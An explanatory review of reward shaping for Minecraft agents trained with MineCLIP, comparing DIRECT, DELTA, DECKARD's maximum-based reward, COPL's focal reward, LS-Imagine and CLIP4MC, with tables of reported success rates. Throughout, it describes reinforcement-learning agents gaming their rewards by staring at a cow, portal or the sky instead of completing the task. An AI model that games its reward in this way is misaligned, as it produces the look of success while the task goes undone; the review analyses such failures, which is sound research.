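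How much the leftover matters depends on whether the agent has any other reward. If success ends the episode, an agent rewarded for the level of the score loses the reward it would have got by continuing to stare. Under DELTA, the agent gets nothing for waiting while the score stays the same, so even a small success reward makes finishing worthwhile.

In their main experiments, Fan and colleagues used DELTA only on the creative tasks, which include the portal task and have no success reward. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of the original task, but here the original reward is always zero, so every policy is equally good. If DELTA were pure shaping, every policy would get the same return of −P₀ in an endless episode, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the portal to a patch of grass.

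In long episodes, the leftover 1 per cent therefore determines which policy is best. Multiplying a reward by 0.01 doesn't change which policy earns the most, so the best policy under DELTA is the same as under the raw probability, even if that policy is to stare from a distance. The only difference is the term γᵀP_T, which gives the final score extra weight, but after 500 steps that weight is less than 1 per cent.

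DELTA can still change what the agent learns, because training seldom finds the best policy. An agent that is stuck staring no longer earns 0.57 at each step, and it gets an immediate reward for any step that raises the score. If P rises steadily on the way to the portal, this should help the agent approach it. But MineCLIP's score follows distance only loosely. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports four rank correlations between the MineCLIP reward and the distance to a visible target, ranging from −0.374 to −0.585. A correlation of −1 would mean that the reward always rises as the distance shrinks. And once the agent is close, DELTA rewards it for going through the portal only if doing so raises the score further.

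Fan and colleagues say they confirmed empirically that DELTA works better than DIRECT for static objects, but they give no results with DIRECT for comparison. With DELTA, agents found the portal in 37.4 ± 40.8 per cent of episodes using the attention version of MineCLIP and in 89.8 ± 5.7 per cent using the averaging version. Fan and colleagues also used MineCLIP to determine which episodes counted as successes, so an agent that stared at the portal without entering it might have passed.

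### The cost on cows and sheep

Fan and colleagues do give figures for the four animal tasks, where DELTA did badly. They compared it with DIRECT and with the raw probability, which they call DIRECT-Naive. The table shows success rates in per cent with the attention version of MineCLIP.

| Task | DIRECT | Raw probability | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 8.6 ± 1.2 | 7.6 ± 5.2 |
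| Hunt cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Shear sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 1.5 |
| Hunt sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The result is clearest for hunting cows, where the success rate fell from 83.5 per cent to zero and varied little between runs. For milking, the average fell from 64.5 to 7.6 per cent, but the DIRECT runs varied so much that the size of the drop is uncertain. Agents trained with only the success reward also almost never succeeded at these tasks, so adding DELTA to that reward helped very little except on milking.

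These tasks have a success reward, which is where the theory favours DELTA most. But the theory is about which policy is best, and an agent that never finds the cow doesn't benefit from a reward whose best policy is the right one. Though DIRECT wrongly rewards agents for standing next to a cow, it kept them near cows long enough for many to learn to milk or hunt one. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* also found that potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, although learning was much less sensitive to the scale of the potential-based terms.

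A moving target makes DELTA noisy. When a cow wanders out of view, the score falls and the agent loses reward, regardless of what it did. When the agent hits a cow, the cow runs away, so the correct action may be penalized immediately. DIRECT is less affected because it still rewards the agent for every step the cow is in view.

The raw-probability column complicates this explanation. That version rewards the level of the score, as DIRECT does, but its results are about as bad as DELTA's. It differs from DIRECT only in that it doesn't subtract the chance level and set negative values to zero. Fan and colleagues added both operations because they considered probabilities below chance highly uncertain. DELTA lacks both too. Subtracting the chance level alone wouldn't change DELTA, because it cancels between steps, but the floor at zero would. Some of DELTA's failure may therefore come from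 random changes in low scores, which it turns into rewards and penalties while no animal is in sight. Calculating the change in the DIRECT reward instead of in P would show how much, but Fan and colleagues don't report that test.

### Paying only at a new maximum

Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, use MineCLIP differently in DECKARD, an agent that learns to craft items. A language model guesses which ingredients and tools each item requires, and the agent trains a separate small policy for each thing it has to gather, such as logs, sand or cobblestone, which, like the portal, don't move.

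DECKARD's reward uses MineCLIP's alignment score directly, without comparing it with negative prompts:

reward = 0.005 × max(0, average score over the last 50 steps − 21)

The agent receives this reward only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode, and it receives 1 when the target item enters its inventory. If the score then stays level, the agent receives nothing more, so it can't keep collecting reward by staring. Looking away and back doesn't help either, because the old maximum still stands. Unlike DELTA, this reward doesn't penalize a falling score, so the agent can turn away to walk around a tree without losing reward.

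As written, though, the formula gives a reward equal to the score itself at each new maximum, not the increase since the last one. MineDojo's hand-written distance reward counts only the increase, so an agent earns the same total whether it covers the distance in one step or twenty. Under DECKARD's formula, an agent earns more if its score rises slowly. The table shows the total reward for a smoothed score that climbs from 21 to 25 in equal steps, each setting a new maximum.

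| Steps from 21 to 25 | Total if the level is paid | Total if the increase is paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.02 |

If the score rises in 100 small steps, the agent gets as much reward from those steps as from obtaining the item. DECKARD's discount factor is 0.999, so the delay hardly reduces the total reward.

An agent may not even need to control its score this finely, because the averaging can produce a slow climb by itself. Suppose the score has been 21 for a while, and the agent then stares at a tree, which gives a score of 25. The 50-step average then rises by 0.08 per step for 50 steps. If the rule compares averages, each of those steps is a new maximum, and the agent collects 0.51 in total, half the reward for success. If the rule compares single scores, only the first step counts, and the agent gets almost nothing. The description by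 Nottingham and colleagues is consistent with either rule.

They report no agent that exploited this. The policies receive the screen as input but not the score, which would make it hard to learn to raise the score by tiny amounts. The incentive is also limited in a way that DIRECT's is not, since the agent has to keep setting new records. Still, setting the reward equal to the increase would remove the incentive altogether, because the rewards would add up to the final maximum minus the starting value, just as DELTA's add up to P_T − P₀.

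*Object Memory Transformer for Object Goal Navigation* (2022) had already rewarded an agent with the full score, not just the increase, at each new maximum. The agent searches for a given object and receives the fraction of its view that the object fills whenever that fraction is the highest so far in the episode. Success gives 5, and every other step gives -0.01. If the fraction grows from 0 to 0.5 in 20 equal steps, the agent receives a total of 5.25 on the way, more than for success. The small penalty discourages standing still but does little to discourage a slow approach.

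Some tasks require the agent to stay put. Breaking a block in Minecraft takes several steps of continuous attack, during which neither the distance nor the view has to improve. *RL-GPT*, which also uses a distance reward, rewards the agent for reaching a new closest distance in combat tasks, but for staying close to the block in mining tasks. A reward for new maxima doesn't encourage the agent to stay close. DECKARD may manage without that encouragement because its policies start from VPT, a model that had already learned many Minecraft skills from videos of human play.

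Nottingham and colleagues did not test their reward against DIRECT, DELTA or the success reward alone. Their experiments varied the language model's guidance and the number of errors in its recipes. They also compared fine-tuned policies with the original VPT model, but those policies received the MineCLIP reward and the success reward together, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

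## Agents that watch a cow from a distance, and rewards based on its size in view

Fan and colleagues considered staring a problem with portals and other stationary targets. Haobin Jiang and Zongqing Lu found that agents also stare at animals. Their paper, *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that agents trained on the MineCLIP reward tend to stare at the target from a distance instead of approaching it. Their remedy, COPL, rewards the agent according to how large the target looks on the screen and how close it is to the centre.

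### A score that follows distance only loosely

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier hint of this in *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*. They ran Fan and colleagues' agent on three tasks (harvesting logs, hunting cows and hunting sheep), and it succeeded in at most 1 per cent of episodes. They blamed its dense reward, which they said was "not consistently higher" when the agent moved closer to the target. They said this in passing and did not measure how the reward changed with distance.

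In the conference version of their paper, Jiang and Lu give the rewards they recorded at three moments while an agent walked towards a cow it was supposed to milk.

| Frame | MineCLIP reward | Jiang and Lu's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (farthest) | 0.856 | 0.029 |
| 35 | 0.574 | 0.046 |
| 45 (nearest) | 0.600 | 0.071 |

This agent's MineCLIP reward fell by 30 per cent as it walked up to the cow. The evidence is three frames from one episode, chosen to make a point, so it shows that the reward can fall as an agent approaches its target, but not how often this happens. Jiang and Lu also call the MineCLIP reward "uncorrelated" with distance and credit Cai and colleagues for this observation. That claim is stronger than what Cai and colleagues wrote and than the results in Jiang and Lu's own appendix, where reward and distance are moderately correlated.

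There are good reasons to expect the reward to depend only loosely on the agent's distance from the cow. A clip with a cow in it matches "hunt a cow" better than it matches prompts about other animals, whether the cow is three blocks away or fifteen. Once the cow is recognizable, moving closer may barely raise the probability. With one negative prompt and a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity already gives a probability of 0.993. The wording of the prompt may even make a distant view score higher. Jiang and Lu's hunting prompt was "hunt a cow on plains with a diamond sword", and an agent that stands well back has the cow, the plains and its own sword on screen together, while up close the cow hides much of the plains.

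Hunting suffers most because one lucky action isn't enough. A cow, sheep or pig takes at least two hits with a diamond sword to kill, and it runs away after the first. The agent has to approach, aim and strike, then chase the animal and hit it again.

A rough calculation shows how an agent could get stuck watching a cow from a distance. Jiang and Lu gave a reward of 100 for a kill, used a discount factor of 0.99 and stopped episodes after 200 steps. Suppose that the agent earns 0.856 per step from afar and 0.6 per step up close, as in the table, and that a kill ends the episode.

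- Watching from afar for the whole episode is worth about 74.
- Approaching and killing the cow after 50 steps is worth about 84.
- Approaching and never killing it is worth about 52.

A skilled agent should therefore hunt the cow. But approaching earns more reward than watching only if the agent succeeds in more than two thirds of its attempts, and an agent early in training almost never succeeds.

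### Finding the cow in the picture

MineCLIP's image encoder splits each frame into small patches, computes an embedding for each, and blends these into a single embedding for the frame, where the cow's location is no longer explicit. Jiang and Lu recover the location in five steps, without any retraining.

1. GPT-4 reads the instruction and names the thing the agent has to aim at. For "hunt a cow in plains with a diamond sword" this is the cow. For "harvest wool", it is the sheep.
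2. The image encoder returns one embedding per patch. Jiang and Lu get these by removing the attention operation from its last layer, which would mix information from different patches. They adapted this trick from MaskCLIP, a method that does the same with ordinary CLIP.
3. Each patch embedding goes through MineCLIP's temporal aggregator alone, as if it were a video one frame long. This makes it comparable with MineCLIP's text embeddings.
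4. A softmax compares each patch with the word "cow" and a list of negative words, and gives the probability that the patch shows a cow. Arranged in their original positions, these probabilities form a confidence map.
5. A filter cleans the map. If some other word fits a patch better than "cow", the patch gets 0. Of the remaining patches, those with a probability below 0.2 also get 0 and the others get 1.

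The negative words serve the same purpose as the negative prompts in MineDojo's reward, but they name objects instead of tasks. Jiang and Lu took the 100 most distinctive words from the subtitles of Minecraft videos and removed verbs and irrelevant nouns. The remaining 71 include "grass", "sky", "tree", "pig" and "sheep". If the target is on the list, they remove it before using the list.

They compared the maps with Grounded SAM, a general-purpose object detector, on 14 Minecraft screenshots from a Google image search. The modified MineCLIP found 22 of the 24 objects in the screenshots, although it was never trained to locate objects, and Grounded SAM found 14. The test counted only missed objects and did not measure false detections, such as a patch of dirt identified as a cow, which an agent can exploit to get reward.

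### The focal reward

Jiang and Lu's "focal reward" turns the cleaned map into a single number:

r = mean over all patches of m(i, j) × k(i, j)

k(i, j) = exp(−(i − μ₁)² / 2σ₁² − (j − μ₂)² / 2σ₂²)

Here m(i, j) is the map's value, 0 or 1, for the patch in row i and column j, and k(i, j) is a weight that is greatest in the middle of the screen (μ₁, μ₂). The widths σ₁ and σ₂ are a third of the map's height and a third of its width. On a small map of 5 × 5 patches, the weights are:

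| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

To get the reward, one adds up the weights of the patches that show a cow and divides by 25.

| View | Sum of weights | Focal reward |
|---|---|---|
| no cow | 0 | 0 |
| distant cow, one corner patch | 0.24 | 0.009 |
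| distant cow, centre patch | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| near cow, middle nine patches | 7.13 | 0.285 |
| cow fills the screen | 13.28 | 0.531 |

The agent can raise its reward by turning towards the cow (from the second row to the third) and then walking up to it. Halving the distance roughly quadruples the cow's area in view, so the reward grows slowly at first and steeply as the agent gets close.

The weights have two purposes. They encourage the agent to centre the cow, which also aims at it, because Minecraft applies an action to whatever is under the crosshair in the middle of the screen. They also discourage the agent from trying to keep several animals in view. Suppose two distant cows appear at opposite ends of the middle row. Without the weights, the agent would earn 0.08, twice as much as for one cow, and would lose half its reward by turning to either. With the weights, it earns 0.039 for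 the two cows, slightly less than for a single cow in the centre.

Jiang and Lu tested this by doubling the number of animals. Agents hunted the cow successfully in 67.0 ± 15.0 per cent of episodes with the weights and 14.5 ± 21.8 per cent without them. For the sheep, the rates were 82.3 ± 3.4 per cent with the weights and 59.8 ± 23.0 per cent without them.

### Results on four hunting tasks

In the main comparison, the agent started on a plain with a diamond sword and three kinds of animal nearby. Jiang and Lu trained four agents for each combination of task and reward, for a million steps each. Every agent received a reward of 100 for killing the right animal. One group received no other reward, and another also received a novelty reward for views whose MineCLIP embedding was unfamiliar. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the spread between runs.

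| Task | Success reward only | Novelty | MineCLIP | Focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt cow | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3.5 ± 3.0 | 3.8 ± 4.8 | 71.3 ± 9.7 |
| Hunt sheep | 2.5 ± 3.0 | 28.8 ± 23.0 | 5.3 ± 2.9 | 68.8 ± 25.3 |
| Hunt pig | 0.5 ± 0.6 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 58.3 ± 7.8 |
| Hunt chicken | 0.5 ± 0.6 | 4.8 ± 1.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 29.5 ± 10.9 |

The focal reward has the highest average on all four tasks, and on each one its lead over MineCLIP is larger than the spread between runs. On sheep, its results overlap with the novelty reward's because both varied a lot. Although one hit can kill a chicken, chickens were the hardest, probably because they are small and difficult to aim at.

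The action space helps to explain how a reward with no information about attacking taught agents to hunt. At each step, Jiang and Lu's agents choose both a movement and one of three interactions: attack, use or nothing. An agent that picks at random therefore attacks on a third of its steps, while in Fan and colleagues' experiments "attack" was one action out of 89. Once the focal reward has brought the agent up to a cow with the crosshair on it, the agent lands its first hits by chance, and the success reward can then teach it to hunt.

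On simpler tasks, the advantage was smaller or absent. The focal reward beat MineCLIP at milking cows and shearing sheep, but the two did about equally well at chopping trees, where three of four runs learned the task with each reward. To break a block of wood, the agent has to attack for about six steps in a row, and a better view of the tree doesn't help with that.

The comparison gives the focal reward some advantage. Jiang and Lu tried three weights for it on two of these tasks and kept the best, but left MineCLIP's weight at 1. They also left out self-imitation, which Fan and colleagues had used when their MineCLIP agents hunted cows successfully. The table shows that the focal reward works much better in this set-up, but the set-up probably contributed to MineCLIP's failure.

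A second set of figures in the paper is unusable. Jiang and Lu also tested the focal reward without the filter, and a version that rewards the agent for the change in the reward, like MineDojo's DELTA. The results for the unfiltered version are identical to the MineCLIP column above, including the spreads, and those for the change version are identical to the novelty column. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it appears in both versions of the paper. Jiang and Lu conclude that the filter helps, but there are no reliable numbers to support this.

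### Does size in view measure distance?

Jiang and Lu checked the size-based reward directly by sampling 10,000 steps per task from their trained agents and comparing both rewards with the true distance to the target, which the simulator can supply. They used Spearman's rank correlation, on which a reward that always rose as distance fell would score −1.

| Reward | Cow | Sheep | Pig | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
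| Focal | −0.704 | −0.701 | −0.761 | −0.835 |
| MineCLIP | −0.374 | −0.585 | −0.460 | −0.544 |

The focal reward does better on every animal, but the figures are hard to interpret because Jiang and Lu set the target's distance to infinity when it was out of sight. If those steps are part of the sample, a reward can get a strong correlation just by detecting whether the animal is in view.

A reward that is zero when no cow is visible and otherwise varies at random has a rank correlation of −0.48 with distance if the cow is out of sight for a fifth of the steps. This is close to MineCLIP's average. If the cow is out of sight for half the steps, the correlation is −0.86, stronger than any in Jiang and Lu's table. The table's caption refers to the distance to a target "in sight", which may mean that they left out steps where the target wasn't visible. If they didn't, the table could largely reflect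 how well each reward detects the animal's presence. Correlations for the visible steps alone would show whether the rewards also track distance.

Jiang and Lu could have rewarded the agent based on its true distance from the cow instead of the cow's size in view, but ordinary play doesn't show that distance and many environments don't provide it. *RL-GPT* does base rewards on distance, which it measures with simulated lidar rays.

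### Standing close without acting

Like MineDojo's DIRECT reward, the focal reward scores the current view at every step. An agent can still earn reward without attacking the cow, but the best place to stand is now right in front of it rather than far away. Rewards based on exact distance have the same problem. For mining tasks, *RL-GPT* gives a reward of 2 at every step the agent is closer than 1.5 to the target block, whether or not it is mining.

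The agent's incentive to watch the cow instead of killing it depends on the weight of the focal reward, which Jiang and Lu set to 5. Watching from the nearest distance in the first table, where the focal reward is 0.071, is worth about 31 over a whole episode, well below the 100 for a kill. Watching would be worth more than killing if the cow stayed close enough to keep the focal reward above 0.23, for example by filling the middle nine patches of the 5 × 5 example. In practice, cows wander off, and an agent that attacks at random will usually hit one before it learns to hold back.

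With a weight of 50, even the reward for the farthest view in that table (0.029) would add up to about 125 over an episode, giving the agent good reason to leave the cow alive. Jiang and Lu found that weights of 50 and 0.5 both worked worse than 5 on cows and sheep. They show only success rates over time for these runs, so the agents may have failed for some other reason, but the result at 50 is what one would expect if the focal reward competed with the success reward.

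The focal reward also doesn't use the verb. "Hunt a cow" and "milk a cow" both become "cow", so the two tasks have exactly the same dense reward, and only the simulator's success test distinguishes them. Jiang and Lu acknowledge that this gives up some of MineCLIP's theoretical generality. MineCLIP can in principle score the action as well as the object, but it seems to have done so too weakly to be of much use for hunting.

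### Patches that look like the target

The filter can make recognition errors worse. A patch counts fully as cow if "cow" is the best-fitting word and its probability is at least 0.2, so a brown patch at 0.21 earns as much as a perfect view at 0.99. The softmax also divides all the probability among the listed words, so an animal that isn't on the list is counted as something that is. "Llama" isn't listed, so when the target is a cow, a llama's patches could be counted as "horse", "sheep" or "cow". The four hunting tasks above could not reveal this problem because the animals near the agent were all on the list.

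The filter could also wrongly reject patches that show the target. When the target is a sheep, "wool" stays among the negative words, and a patch from the middle of a sheep shows only wool. If "wool" fits that patch better than "sheep", the filter sets the patch to zero, and the agent would lose reward as it approached the sheep.

Jiang and Lu trained one agent on several tasks with the confidence map as an input, and their tests give some evidence on confusion between targets. They asked the agent to hunt four kinds of animal it had never hunted before. All four kinds, including llamas and mushroom cows, which are not on the word list, were near the agent in every test. Depending on the target, 89 to 97 per cent of the animals it killed were the right kind, so the unlisted animals seldom led it to kill the wrong one. The agent did less well at gathering. It had to fetch water with an empty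 bucket while cows stood nearby, and when it filled the bucket with water or milk, it came back with milk 44 per cent of the time. The map may have marked cows as water, but the agent had also practised milking with the same bucket, so habit is at least as likely an explanation.

### Tasks without a visible target

COPL needs a target object, so Jiang and Lu list tasks like "build a house", where the object doesn't exist yet, as a limitation. They did try two creative tasks, digging a hole and laying carpet, with "hole" and "carpet" as the targets.

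Agents trained on either reward kept laying carpets, but the two rewards led to different behavior with holes. The agent with the MineCLIP reward typically dug out one block, then stood beside the shallow hole and looked at it. The agent with the focal reward stood inside its hole and kept digging downwards. Jiang and Lu consider both reasonable readings of "dig a hole", which is fair, since the prompt doesn't specify a depth. Still, the first agent stopped as soon as its view matched the prompt, like the agents that stare at cows. The second may have kept digging because a hole fills more of the view from inside, in which case the reward for size happened to suit the task.

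### Zooming in on a still image

Another way to reward approaching is to simulate an approach and score it with MineCLIP. *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called LS-Imagine. The method takes a single frame and chooses a window in it, 15 per cent of the frame's width and height. It then cuts out 16 pictures that close in on the window and enlarges each to full size. Played in order, these look roughly like a video of walking towards that spot. MineCLIP scores the clip against the instruction, for example "cut a tree".

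Li and colleagues repeat this for 81 window positions and average the scores where windows overlap. The result is an "affordance map", which marks the parts of the view that seem worth approaching. Processing 81 clips per frame would be far too slow during training, so they calculate the maps for 2,000 images and train a smaller network to reproduce them.

The reward, like Jiang and Lu's, is the mean of the map multiplied by a Gaussian centred on the screen. The map differs because MineCLIP scores a moving clip against the whole instruction, including the verb. But every clip uses the same zoom, so differences between windows can come only from what the windows contain. The zoom also leaves out whatever lies between the agent and the target, so a sheep on the far side of a ravine produces the same kind of clip as one across a meadow.

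LS-Imagine adds this reward to the ordinary MineCLIP reward and a reward for success. The agent also learns a model of the game and practises inside it. When the map has a sharp peak, the agent can jump ahead in this simulated practice to the enlarged view, as if it had already walked there. Li and colleagues compared LS-Imagine with DreamerV3, on which they based their model of the game. The table shows success rates in per cent after a million steps of training.

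| Task | LS-Imagine | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest log | 80.6 | 53.3 |
| Collect water | 77.3 | 55.7 |
| Harvest sand | 62.7 | 59.9 |
| Shear sheep | 54.3 | 25.1 |
| Mine iron ore | 20.3 | 16.8 |

The gains are large for logs, water and sheep, and small for sand and iron. They come from the whole method, so the table doesn't show how much the zoom-based reward contributed. When Li and colleagues removed that reward and kept the rest, agents learned more slowly early in training, which suggests that it mainly helps them find the target. Removing the imagined jumps also reduced performance.

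Li and colleagues also report that their agents reach higher MineCLIP scores than DreamerV3's, and take this as a sign that the agents find relevant objects sooner. This is weak evidence, because the agents were trained to raise that score, and an agent that had learned to stare at a cow from a distance would also score well.

The method has some of the same limits as COPL. Li and colleagues consider it unsuitable for games with a fixed camera and for tasks such as driving, where success involves more than approaching an object. They claim that the map, unlike object recognition, can give guidance when the target is hidden. In their examples, the map for finding a village highlights a forest and an open hillside with no village in sight, and the map for mining highlights the side of a mountain. MineCLIP may have learned from its training videos where players tend to go. In the mining example,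 the agent earns reward for keeping the mountainside in the centre of its view, but it gets no closer to the ore unless it digs.

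## An agent that looks at the sky when told to hunt a chicken, and cleaner training data

Jiang and colleagues, including both COPL authors, found that agents can also learn to look at something unrelated to the task. Agents trained to hunt a chicken with rewards from the official version of MineCLIP tended to keep looking at the sky, and their success rate was 0.0 per cent in all four training runs.

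Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that MineCLIP gives a high reward for views of the sky. They don't report the rewards for those views or how many runs ended this way. Where the agents looked suggests a faulty reward, but the success rate alone wouldn't, because chickens are hard to hunt anyway. In Jiang and Lu's experiments, agents rewarded only for the kill succeeded in 0.5 per cent of episodes.

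Jiang and colleagues attribute this behavior to the many YouTube clips that don't match their transcripts. If players often talk about chickens while the screen shows something else, MineCLIP may learn to connect the word with the wrong pictures. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2023) noticed the same problem when they trained agents with MineCLIP in *LiFT*. They point out that players often explain an action long after doing it, and MineDojo's procedure would then pair the explanation with whatever is on screen by then.

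This is plausible, but Jiang and colleagues did not test it directly. They could have counted how many transcripts about chickens were paired with pictures of the sky, or compared the scores that different models give the same view of it. The softmax could also produce such a reward without any mismatched clips. Suppose there are four prompts, and an empty sky is 0.01 closer in cosine similarity to the chicken prompt than to each of the other three. At a temperature of 0.01, the chicken prompt gets a probability of 0.48, and the agent earns a DIRECT reward of 0.23 for every step it spends looking at the sky.

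In the documented Minecraft cases, agents stare either at the target or at the sky. None of these papers reports an agent that fixes on a matching texture, such as a patch of dirt that resembles a cow's hide. Fan and colleagues mention texture only to explain why unadapted CLIP can recognize oceans and holes in Minecraft.

### Repairing the clips and transcripts

Jiang and colleagues built a new training set from MineDojo's videos in five steps.

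1. They replaced YouTube's automatic transcripts, which had overlapping passages, misheard words and no punctuation. Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribed the audio again, and another program added punctuation to produce sentences of 10 to 35 words.
2. They searched these sentences for MineDojo's keywords and chose passages that contained as many of them as possible.
3. They cut out 16 seconds of video around the midpoint of each passage, and took 1.28 million of the resulting pairs.
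4. They split each clip into three segments at the points where the picture changed most, as measured by MineCLIP's embeddings of the frames. They kept only the segment that best matched the transcript, so that a clip wouldn't jump from chopping a tree to sorting the inventory.
5. They kept the better half of the pairs, 640,000 in all. Clips in which the target named in the transcript looked largest came first. If these didn't fill the quota, they added the clips with the highest overall similarity between video and text.

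To measure the target, they used MineCLIP to locate it patch by patch, much as COPL does. They then drew a box around the largest connected group of matching patches and calculated its area. For the ranking in the last step, they added up the areas over all frames of a clip.

The procedure can discard a bad pair but can't repair every kind of mismatch. If a player shears a sheep and talks about it 30 seconds later, the clip misses the shearing, and the procedure doesn't search earlier in the video for it. The filters also depend on the official MineCLIP, the model whose errors they are meant to remove. If MineCLIP associates chickens with the sky, a clip of the sky with a transcript about chickens will get a high similarity score and may stay in the training set. The size filter helps only if MineCLIP doesn't mistake patches of sky for a chicken.

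(Jiang and colleagues give the size of the new set as one week of video and 160 million words. Neither figure can be right. Even if each segment lasted only a third of 16 seconds, 640,000 of them would run for about 40 days, and at 35 words each the transcripts would contain 22 million words.)

### Did the cleaning help?

To test the effect of the data, Jiang and colleagues trained the same MineCLIP architecture on three datasets. The first was a random sample of MineDojo's released clips, which should be close to the original training data. The second was the cleaned data filtered only by overall similarity, and the third also used the size filter. The table shows success rates in per cent, with standard errors over four runs.

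| Reward model | Milk cow | Shear sheep | Hunt cow (500,000 steps) | Hunt cow (1 million steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 81.7 ± 1.0 | 68.5 ± 3.6 | 1.0 ± 0.5 | 4.0 ± 2.6 |
| Cleaned, no size filter | 80.7 ± 1.1 | 73.6 ± 1.5 | 0.7 ± 0.7 | 12.1 ± 12.0 |
| Cleaned, with size filter | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 15.6 ± 8.7 | 17.3 ± 10.6 |
| Official MineCLIP | 84.1 ± 0.5 | 73.2 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 11.6 ± 11.1 |

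The choice of data made little difference to milking and shearing. The average for hunting cows rose as the data got cleaner, but the runs varied so much that this could be chance. The test didn't include chickens, so it can't show whether mismatched clips caused the agents to look at the sky. The evidence for that explanation would be much stronger if agents trained with the random-sample model also looked at the sky and those trained with the cleaned models didn't.

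In *CLIP4MC*, the first version of this research, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested six tasks, including milking, shearing and finding animals. They report that models trained without filtering for similarity failed on most of them, but give no success rates for those models. In the later experiments, however, agents rewarded by the random-sample model milked the cow in over 80 per cent of episodes. Mismatched data therefore doesn't always ruin the reward, and its effect seems to depend on the rest of the set-up.

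### Wrong labels for distant targets

Cleaner data doesn't teach a model to score a nearby cow higher than a distant one. Jiang and colleagues designed CLIP4MC so that its score would rise as the agent approached its target. They kept MineCLIP's architecture but changed how the model learns from clips with small targets.

They first tried giving these clips less weight in training. This didn't work, because the model still learned to separate the right pairs from the wrong ones. A smaller weight makes each update weaker but doesn't change its direction.

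They then changed the labels. During training, a clip with a small target sometimes trades places with a random clip from the same batch, so the model learns from a wrong pairing. The probability of a swap is

P_swap = 0.5 × max(0, 1 − A / (0.02 × H × W))

where A is the area of the box around the target, and H and W are the height and width of the frame. A frame of 160 × 256 pixels has an area of 40,960, and 2 per cent of that is about 819. For a target in a box of 16 × 16 pixels, A is 256, and the probability is 0.5 × (1 − 256/819) = 0.34. It would be 0.5 for a target of size zero, and it is zero for any target that covers at least 2 per cent of the frame.

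The swaps lower the similarity that the model learns for small targets. Contrastive training pushes the fraction for the true caption towards 1, but if a clip appears with its own caption in only 66 per cent of updates, the training loss is lowest when that fraction is about 0.66. The limit of 0.5 keeps the swaps from outnumbering the correct pairings. It is also meant to preserve what the model has learned about tasks without a visible target, such as digging a hole.

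Sixteen pixels is also the width of one patch in the image encoder. If the boxes follow the edges of the patches, the rule has very few levels:

| Patches in the box | Share of the frame | Probability of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| 4 or more | 2.5% or more | 0 |

The rule doesn't train the model to score a cow that fills the screen higher than one that covers four patches. An animal that covers four patches may be close enough to hunt, though. With Minecraft's default field of view, a cow covers 2 per cent of the frame at roughly five blocks and a chicken at roughly two, and a player can hit an animal from about three.

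### Results on eight tasks

Jiang and colleagues compared CLIP4MC with the official MineCLIP and a version of MineCLIP they trained on the cleaned data without swaps. For each task and reward model, they trained four agents for a million steps each. All the agents also received a reward for success. The table shows success rates in per cent, with standard errors.

| Task | Official MineCLIP | Retrained MineCLIP | CLIP4MC |
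|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 84.1 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.5 ± 2.0 |
| Shear sheep | 73.2 ± 1.8 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 74.6 ± 2.1 |
| Combat spider | 82.7 ± 2.5 | 75.4 ± 10.1 | 85.8 ± 0.9 |
| Combat zombie | 57.4 ± 3.7 | 63.6 ± 8.7 | 70.4 ± 8.3 |
| Hunt cow | 11.6 ± 11.1 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 39.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hunt sheep | 28.5 ± 16.7 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 45.9 ± 7.2 |
| Hunt pig | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 30.6 ± 8.4 |
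| Hunt chicken | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 26.1 ± 3.5 |

The three models did about equally well at milking and shearing, where one successful action is enough. Their differences in combat were small compared with the errors. CLIP4MC's advantage is in the four hunting tasks, where the agent has to chase an animal that runs away. Its lead over the official MineCLIP is clear for pigs and chickens and fairly clear for cows, but the sheep results overlap.

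The evidence that cleaner data alone solved the chicken problem is weaker. Jiang and colleagues say that agents trained with the retrained MineCLIP behaved promisingly, but these agents averaged 15.3 per cent with a standard error of 10.6. Runs of 0, 0, 16 and 45 per cent would give about the same figures, so some of the agents may still have failed completely. Across all four hunting tasks, the retrained model averages 9.5 points more than the official one, with a standard error of about 8.

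The retrained model had other advantages. Jiang and colleagues trained it for 20 passes through the data, or about 32,000 updates, while the official MineCLIP had two passes and about 2,500 updates. They then chose the version that worked best for training agents, which they couldn't do with the official model because it came from elsewhere.

The comparison between CLIP4MC and the retrained MineCLIP is fairer, because both had the same data, number of passes and selection. CLIP4MC leads by an average of 15.7 points on the hunting tasks, with a standard error of about 7, which is reasonable evidence that the swaps help. However, the four runs appear to repeat only the agent's training, not the reward model's, so a second CLIP4MC trained the same way might do better or worse.

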